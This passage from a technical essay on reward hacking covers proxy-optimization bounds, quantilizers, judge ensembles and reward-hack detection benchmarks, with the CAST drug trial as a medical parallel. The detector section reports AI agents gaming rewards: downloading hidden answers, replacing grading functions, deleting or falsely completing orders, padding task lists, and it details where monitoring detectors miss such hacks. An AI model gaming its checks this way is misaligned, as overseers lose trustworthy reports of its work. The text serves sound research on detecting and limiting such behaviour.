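So far the designer has known the correct correlation. In practice, the estimate of $r$ would come from people who score examples of the reference policy's behaviour, and they may not see $u$ either. If they see $m$ and $v$, their best guess at the true reward is $0.6m$, which correlates perfectly with the proxy. The designer therefore concludes that $r=1$, and the guaranteed gain equals the proxy gain, 0.8, even with an exact density ratio. This correctly bounds the gain in the reward the raters would assign, but not the gain in the true reward.

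The guarantee can be wrong even when the raters notice $u$ but give it too little weight. If they give it half its proper weight, the estimated correlation is 0.83. With the full divergence of 1.69, the bound then guarantees a gain of 0.10, but the policy actually loses 0.16.

The inflation has the same mathematical cause as the shrunken divergence. Raters who make an unbiased guess replace the true reward with its average over everything they cannot see. If they can see everything the proxy depends on, this leaves the covariance with the proxy unchanged but reduces the variance of the scores. The estimated correlation is then

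$$\hat r=r\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_{\text{visible}}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{visible}}$ is the standard deviation of the reward as the raters see it. This is never larger than $\sigma_R$, so the estimate is never too low.

Random mistakes by the raters have the opposite effect, because they add variance unrelated to the proxy. Careless raters can therefore produce a safer estimate than careful ones with the same blind spot. Scoring more examples only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

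### Rare behaviour that a network misses

A network can also fail to detect a shift that is present in its inputs. This probably happened in the pandemic simulator, where the discriminator detected nothing new in the behaviour of ORPO's policy despite the policy's political cost. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the network was undertrained or unable to capture rare events.

Suppose a trained policy does something once in ten thousand steps that the reference policy does once in a billion steps. The density ratio for this behaviour is 100,000, which adds about 10 to the chi-squared divergence. Yet a batch of 1,000 steps from the trained policy has a 90% chance of not containing the behaviour.

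Liu and colleagues prove an error bound for the estimated density ratio, but it offers little protection here. Part of the bound is fixed, and the rest shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data. The bound also limits only the average size of the error under the reference policy, which gives almost no weight to behaviour that policy rarely produces. A network that treated the rare behaviour as ordinary would add only 0.0001 to the average error, yet it would miss the 10 units of divergence.

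### Judges that share an error

If a policy exploits one reward model's mistakes, using an ensemble can keep it from succeeding. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) showed that ensembles are considerably more robust than single reward models, especially if the members differ in their pretraining. But a policy could still hack the ensemble where all the members made similar errors. This fits the small improvement Liu and colleagues got from their ensemble.

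Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much averaging can help. If $J$ judges have errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Adding judges shrinks the first term, but the total never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. In their audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true equivalents may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and they prove that independent noise in that reference judge looks exactly like an error common to the whole panel.

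Disagreement among the judges reveals only the errors they do not share. Adding any quantity to the true quality of each answer and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores the same, so no calculation on the scores can detect the difference. In the eight-outcome example, if five judges each report $0.6m$ plus some noise of their own, their scores are equally compatible with a true reward of $0.6m$ that they all judge correctly and one of $0.6m+0.8u$ in which they all miss $u$. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error takes either evidence from outside the panel or further assumptions.

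In the largest test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. A small language model had written the answers, and about 37% of the problems had a correct one among the 32. Choosing by the judges' average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than choosing by a single judge's score did on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

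### When the shift leaves a trace

The argument so far depends on $u$ being unrelated to everything in the records, but an unmeasured feature may affect a recorded quantity. Suppose the designer also has a sensor $w$, kept for another purpose, that matches $u$ 75% of the time. As $u$ falls, the average of $w$ drops to −0.4. If the discriminator receives $w$ too, the guaranteed gain falls from 0.48 to 0.07. If $w$ matches $u$ 80% of the time, the guaranteed gain falls to −0.01. This is still higher than the actual gain of −0.16, so it is not a valid lower bound, but it is no longer positive.

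A shift is therefore invisible only if it leaves no trace in the recorded data. Anyone who logs car positions can easily find the stopped cars on the ramp, but someone who tracks only average speed would see an improvement.

The choice of records matters just as much for AI agents that use software tools. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to identify telecom records that belonged to the same entity. One agent built a program to do this from the supplied files. Another found the hidden answers in a public repository, downloaded them and converted them to the required format. Both earned the full reward, and the finished file does not show how an agent produced it.

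Zheng and colleagues built a system that logs events on the machine running the test, such as which data reached the grader and where the reward came from. It gave a verdict on 126 of 144 runs, and 96% of those verdicts were right. A language model given only the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time. The lack of logs probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the model could have scored 58% by always answering that no hacking had occurred, if it judged the same runs.

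Better logs don't settle every case. They can record that an agent downloaded a file, but somebody still has to judge whether using it was research or cheating. An agent can also exploit a weak test of success without crossing any technical boundary.

### What detectors catch and miss

Most detectors tested in 2025 and 2026 are language models that read a transcript and judge whether it contains reward hacking. They do well when the hack is explicit and the task is clear. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark of contest-programming problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and missed no known hack. The researchers expected detection to be harder in large code bases with more complex goals.

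*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 5,021 items from six datasets. The best model had an accuracy of 93% and an AUROC of 0.962. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean response, so guessing scores 0.5. The four strongest models with complete results correctly recognized 98% to 100% of the items about reward tampering, such as replacing the grading function with one that always passes. On two datasets of long, tool-using runs, however, their accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower than on the other datasets, and they caught a share of hacks that was 25 to 28 points lower. These two datasets also differ from the rest in length, subject and how the researchers obtained the hacks, so the cause is unclear.

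One of the two is TRACE, which Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. It contains 517 synthetic coding sessions that human reviewers checked. The best model available in January 2026 had an F1 score of 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. F1 accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms. Among the hacks they found, the detectors were good at naming the type of mechanical ones, such as altering a test, and poor at naming the type of those that depended on context, such as leaked information. They also tended to classify a hack as acceptable if the user in the transcript had accepted the result. This repeated the raters' problem of treating a person's approval as evidence about something the person had not noticed.

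#### Hacking and honest failure

A gap between an agent's score and its real progress can come from ordinary mistakes as well as from cheating. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a test in which the two look alike. An agent checks a list of orders against delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its own list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without evidence. But an agent that records the wrong quantities by mistake and marks the orders complete also gets a high score.

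On these cases, the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite achieved an AUROC of 0.80. It caught 9 of 14 attempts to cheat and wrongly flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. With only 14 attempts, the AUROC is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.93. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.64 with the same instructions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had reached 0.960 in the tests by Quan and colleagues, so a detector's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to distinguish hacking from.

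Kezendirane also tried an exploit that the instructions did not mention. The agent added orders from outside the task and completed them, which raised the share of orders completed while required orders stayed unfinished. Gemini usually described these actions correctly, yet it flagged none of 25 such runs, even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. It had all the information it needed here but did not connect the action to the score. The weaker model flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that had not happened. A simple two-rule program caught every attempt at the known exploits, but neither rule covered the new one.

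#### Distance from ordinary behaviour

Another approach looks for policies that have moved unusually far from the reference policy, regardless of the content of their behaviour. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong post, tests this with a small language model that plays a word-guessing game. The model chooses from only 156 words, so the density ratios can be computed exactly. The proxy gives too much credit for letters in the wrong place, while the true score rewards solving the game quickly.

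The post measures distance by the effective sample size, the share of logged games that still carry weight after reweighting to match the new policy. In a large sample, this share equals $1/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is computed from the density ratio over whole games. The table also gives the share of guesses that the logging policy would almost never make except through deliberate random exploration.

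| Policy | Effective sample size | Unfamiliar guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | 0.64 | 5% |
| Genuine improvement | 0.03 | 1% |
| Worse on both proxy and true score | 0.12 | 12% |
| Three hacked policies | 0.00 | 15–16% |

All three hacked policies were far from the logged behaviour, but so was the genuinely improved policy, which fell below the preset reliability threshold of 0.05. The policy that was worse on both scores met that threshold. When the author compared one hacked policy with a harmless one at a similar distance, none of six statistics met a preset standard for detecting hacking specifically. The share of unfamiliar guesses does separate the good policies from the bad ones, but the author noticed this only afterwards and did not test a hack that uses familiar words.

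The success rate would have been misleading too. One hacked policy solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 53% for the model it started from, but it took longer to solve them and its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. The evidence is limited to one small model and one random seed. Seven attempts to produce hacking through ordinary training failed, so the hacked policies were created by having the model imitate a scripted player.

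#### Hacks that no test contains

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need examples of known hacks. In all these tests, someone either planted the hack or recognized it later from the evidence. Zheng and colleagues note that their annotators could classify some failed attempts only because reward records and grader output had survived. Hacks that leave no evidence are either missing from the examples or labeled "clean". A detector's 96% accuracy therefore applies to hacks that somebody could find, and doesn't measure how many others there are.

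## What can expose or limit the shift

Designers who cannot list every feature that matters can still check the trained policy's outcomes or limit how far it departs from ordinary behaviour. Neither requires knowing which feature is missing. Designers can also add features to the list by revising the proxy after each problem or by asking people about cases the evidence leaves open. The next round of optimization can then shift to any feature that is still missing.

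### Judging the trained policy by its outcomes

The most direct test is to run the trained policy, have someone who can see everything that matters score the outcomes, and compare the average with the reference policy's. In the eight-outcome example, where the policy raises $m$ by draining $u$, the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.6 under the trained policy. The average of $n$ scores then has a standard error of $0.6/\sqrt n$, and the loss of 0.16 equals two standard errors when

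$$n=\left(\frac{2\times0.6}{0.16}\right)^2\approx56.$$

With 56 samples, about half of audits would still fall short of two standard errors by chance. About 114 samples raise the chance of detection to 80%. These numbers assume the designer already knows the reference policy's average. Otherwise, reaching two standard errors takes about 213 samples from each policy.

Scores for the reference policy's outcomes can replace an audit only if the designer knows the full density ratios, including how they depend on $u$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) applies the identity behind the guaranteed gain to language models, where the gain in any reward equals that reward's covariance with the density ratio under the original model. In the eight-outcome example, a designer with the full ratios could weight scored reference outcomes by them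 and get the correct answer, −0.16, from about 32 scores. But if the designer computes the ratios without $u$, the same scores give $+0.48$, and adding more scores won't correct the error.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the identity to predict, before any training, how optimizing one reward would affect another. They assume the trained model makes the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of this in their tests on safety and summarization, so the prediction could be inaccurate for an actual training run. The prediction also depends on having a sample from the original model that contains the behaviour training will amplify.

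An audit of the trained policy avoids both problems, provided the judges can see the missing feature. In the 2026 rubric experiment, judges working without the rubric found that training had made most answers worse. But an audit loses its value if designers use it to select policies. If a designer trains 100 policies that each lose 0.16 and audits each one with 56 samples, there is a 90% chance that at least one will appear to have gained.

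### The arrhythmia trial

In a well-documented medical case, the harm showed up only in the true outcome. Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent extra heartbeats. Several drugs suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they also prevent deaths. The extra beats were the proxy, and survival was the true reward.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, and in 1,727 of them a drug suppressed the irregular beats. Only these patients went on to the main comparison, in which chance decided who received the active drug and who received a placebo. So by the proxy, the treatment had already worked in every patient. After an average of ten months, the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, were as follows:

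| Outcome | Active drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia or nonfatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

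More data on the proxy would not have helped, because the link between extra beats and sudden death came from patients who were not taking these drugs, and studying more such patients would have confirmed it. Nonlethal problems such as fainting, angina and heart failure were about equally common in the drug and placebo groups, so a doctor who tracked them as additional features would have seen nothing wrong. The placebo group was necessary because some heart attack survivors die within a year anyway, and a death rate of 7.7% might not have looked unusual on its own.

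The trial also shows the limits of outcome audits. It detected the harm but did not identify the missing feature, and the investigators could not explain how the drugs killed people. It also required giving patients the harmful drugs, and by the preliminary report, 34 more patients had died on them than on placebo. Rarer harms need much larger audits. The difference in total death rates would reach two standard errors with about 190 patients per group, but if both rates were a hundred times lower, it would take about 20,000 per group.

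An audit also covers only the conditions in which it takes place. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors have extended the trial's results to patients with heart conditions it never studied. A designer can make the opposite mistake by assuming that a policy that passed an audit will be safe in a different setting or after further training.

### Quantilizers

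Limiting the density ratio doesn't require anyone to observe the harm first. A *quantilizer* limits it by ranking the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward, taking the top fraction $q$ by probability, and picking at random from these in proportion to how often the reference policy would take them. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a program that maximizes its objective.

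The bound takes one line to prove. A quantilizer takes each action in the top fraction $1/q$ times as often as the reference policy and never takes the others. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, the average therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c].$$

With $q=0.1$, the expected cost is at most ten times the reference policy's, and with $q=0.01$ it is at most a hundred times. These bounds hold even if nobody has measured or thought of $c$.

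In the eight-outcome example, a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ always picks outcomes with $m=+1$. It samples them in the same proportions as the reference policy, so $u$ is still $+1$ half the time and the true reward rises by 0.6. The draining policy could not have come from this procedure, because it produces $(+,-)$ outcomes 3.24 times as often as the reference policy, which exceeds the limit of 2. But a designer who trained a policy in the usual way and then checked the limit using records of $m$ and $v$ would calculate a ratio of 1.8 and accept the draining policy. The quantilizer avoids this error because it samples actual reference behaviour instead of relying on an estimate of the ratio.

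*When to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, explains why no other strategy does better than quantilization under the same assumptions. If a strategy takes some action far more often than the reference policy does, the hidden cost might lie entirely in that action, so a strategy's guarantee can be no better than its largest density ratio allows. Among all strategies with the same largest ratio, the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward. Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions and then taking the best-scoring action doesn't give the same protection, because the program still settles on one action, and the hidden cost of that action has no limit if the possible actions form a continuum.

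### What the limit costs

A smaller $q$ gives more proxy reward but weakens the guarantee. The table assumes the proxy is normally distributed under the reference policy. In the third column, the true reward is the proxy minus a hidden cost, which averages 0.05 standard deviations under the reference policy. The last column drops that assumption and shows how strongly the proxy must correlate with the true reward for the guaranteed gain to be positive, using Liu and colleagues' formula with $\chi^2=1/q-1$.

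| Fraction $q$ | Gain in proxy reward | Lowest possible true reward | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference policy) | 0 | −0.05 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −2.33 | 0.96 |

Narrowing a quantilizer from the top tenth to the top hundredth of the reference policy's actions adds less than one standard deviation of proxy reward but allows ten times as much hidden harm. A quantilizer also cannot choose actions the reference policy would never take, which rules out much of what makes optimization useful.

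The bound is most informative about rare harms, but it still allows them to become more frequent. If one ordinary action in 10,000 causes a disaster, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ may cause a disaster in one action in 1,000. For common harms, the bound can fail to rule anything out. The reference policy in the eight-outcome example already produces $u=-1$ half the time, so a bound of twice that rate allows $u=-1$ every time.

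Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. If a program quantilizes separately at each of five steps with $q=0.1$, it can make a particular sequence of actions 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing over whole sequences restores the tenfold limit, but the program can no longer combine the best step from one sequence with the best step from another. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which quantilizers do badly.

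The quantilizer's guarantee also depends on $c$ never being negative. A quantilizer drops every action outside the top fraction, so it may lose a large unmeasured benefit that ordinary behaviour sometimes brings. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the reference policy has a guarantee. If no action can have a hidden cost above some moderate limit, maximizing the proxy may be better than quantilizing.

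Whether quantilizing helps in practice depends on how many legitimate actions score almost as well as the hacks. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) illustrates this with a program in a boat-racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Its score was only about 20% higher than a winning strategy's, so a program that picked at random among high-scoring strategies might well have raced properly. If a hack scores far above everything else, the designer has to set the threshold low enough to include a lot of ordinary behaviour.

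### Exact probabilities in language models

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write, so developers can compute the density ratio between two models over the complete answer without training a separate network to estimate it. The ratio accounts for a false claim or an insulting tone in the text even if nobody listed it as a feature. The draining policy looked safe because different outcomes were merged, and computing the ratio over the complete answer avoids that.

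The simplest way to use this is *best-of-N* sampling, in which the model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Since the winner must be among the $N$ drafts, sampling makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely as before. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that more drafts at first improve the chance that one of them is good, but also give the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. The possible loss from overrating grows with $\sqrt N$. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers is 0.1, its average error on the selected answers can be up to 0.32 for $N=10$ and up to 3.2 for $N=1000$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a theorem on when there must be a threshold past which further optimization lowers the true reward.

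Huang and colleagues separate the number of drafts from the limit on the density ratio. Their method makes each answer more or less likely by the factor

$$L(y)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, the designer chooses $\beta$, and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Like a quantilizer, it drops low-scoring answers, but above the threshold the factor rises with the score. This is the best policy for the reward model's score minus a $\chi^2$ penalty, and the factor never exceeds roughly the range of the scores divided by $\beta$. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N sampling rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while accuracy under the new method rose and levelled off. The designer still has to choose $\beta$, and the ideal value depends on how wrong the reward model is.

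With exact probabilities, a designer can also combine several models without knowing which are safe. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), the algorithm picks one of $k$ models at random to generate an answer. It accepts that answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all $k$ probabilities. If it accepts nothing within $R$ rounds, it returns no answer. In each round, the chance of returning a harmful answer is at most the average chance among the $s$ safest models. If those models would produce one harmful answer in 100,000 and $R$ is 10, the combined system produces at most one in 10,000. But the algorithm doesn't remove a flaw that all the models share, and it returns no answer when the models disagree too much.

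The limit extends to consequences outside the text only if an answer has the same effect whichever model wrote it. That is plausible for a single answer to a single reader, but less so for a model that advises thousands of investors, because a suggestion that is harmless when one person follows it could move the market when thousands do. The limit also does not cover an agent's hidden actions or files if the developer computes the ratio only over the text the agent displays.

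### Revising the proxy after each audit

When an audit shows a loss, the designer can look for the cause, add it to the proxy and train again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for such revisions holds only near the state for which the designer chose each new proxy. The robot must therefore change the world slowly enough for people to revise the proxy as the state changes, and it must not interfere with the revisions.

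Their recommender example shows how revising the proxy can restart substitution. Fully optimizing a proxy of revenue and engagement gives a true utility of 14.1. Adding diversity to the proxy raises this to 17.3, but well-being still falls to zero. Suppose instead that the designer has stopped training at the best state, where all four attributes are 5 and utility is 20. If the designer then adds diversity and resumes training until the proxy is fully optimized, well-being falls to zero and utility drops to 17.3.

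*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a method that automates the revisions without asking anyone to name a feature. It adds a learned correction to the designer's proxy. In each round, the method trains a policy on the corrected proxy, runs that policy and the reference policy, and asks people which of two runs is better. This lets people check the behavior the latest policy has learned, including any exploits. If the original proxy ranked the runs correctly, the method tries to leave their rewards alone. Otherwise, it mainly lowers the reward of the run that people judged worse.

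Policies trained with the repaired proxies outperformed the reference policy in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments. With the same number of questions, the method matched or beat every alternative, including penalties like those Laidlaw and colleagues use. It remained competitive with the alternatives even when the reference policy was random. The researchers also prove that if the answers contain no errors and cover every possible pair of runs, the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing between rounds.

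The main weakness of this evidence is that the answers were simulated. They came from a formula that compared complete runs using the true reward, so they always reflected the political cost missing from the pandemic proxy. Human judges might overlook that cost, and the correction would then omit it too. The repairs to the glucose proxy also seem to have been incomplete, because performance eventually declined when the researchers trained on the repaired proxy for longer than they had during the repairs. The longer training probably produced policies that exploited errors no earlier policy had exploited and no question had covered.

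The correction can use only what the simulator records. Suppose human judges in the eight-outcome example can see $u$, but the records contain only $m$ and $v$. The judges will prefer the reference policy's runs, so the method will make $m=+1$ less attractive. That can stop the loss, but the policy cannot learn to raise $m$ without changing $u$, which would have gained up to 0.6, unless someone adds $u$ to the records. The 2026 experiment on length penalties showed that even a correction aimed at a known bias can shift other qualities of the answers.

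### Asking where candidate rewards disagree

The designer can also answer questions before training causes any damage. In the three-outcome environment from the derivation of the bound, one candidate reward favours action $a$ and the other favours $b$, and a policy chosen by the regret criterion can only hedge between them. Asking the designer whether $a$ is better than $b$ settles which action to choose. If the answer is $a$, always choosing it is certain to gain 0.82 standard deviations.

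In larger problems, an algorithm can keep several candidate rewards and ask about the behaviour on which they disagree most. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that, for a version of its method that uses such questions when necessary, the total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. A hundred times as many rounds would produce only about ten times the shortfall. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The paper's experiments omit these questions because finding the most informative pair of policies is impractical when the reward is more complicated.

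The experiments include two simpler methods that collect answers about the pairs of runs on which an ensemble of learned rewards disagrees most. One learns a reward from scratch and the other corrects the proxy. The first did about as well as the repair method in traffic, but it was less stable in most of the other environments, where its policies sometimes got worse as it collected more answers. The second often failed to find a good correction even after many questions. With the same number of answers, comparing the latest policy with the reference policy usually worked better. Disagreement among the learned rewards can reveal gaps in the designer's knowledge, but the latest policy shows which of those gaps optimization is currently exploiting.

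Neither method queries people about a feature that makes no difference to any candidate reward. In the eight-outcome example, a designer who knows only $m$ and $v$ might consider the rewards $0.6m+0.8v$ and $0.6m-0.8v$. These differ only in how they treat $v$, so the algorithm compares outcomes that differ in $v$. People who can see $u$ will choose the outcome with $v=+1$ about half the time, and the designer will correctly conclude that $v$ doesn't matter. But the candidates then no longer differ, so the remaining uncertainty seems to be gone, and if the designer therefore trains harder on $m$, this will reduce $u$ further.

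People's answers can contain a clue about $u$. When two outcomes have the same $m$ and $v$ but differ in $u$, people will sometimes strongly prefer one of them. An algorithm that looks only for disagreement among candidates would never ask about such a pair, since every candidate scores both outcomes equally. Designers could include a few of these pairs and ask about each one several times. If people keep choosing the same outcome, they are probably not answering carelessly, and the designers can ask them why they prefer it.
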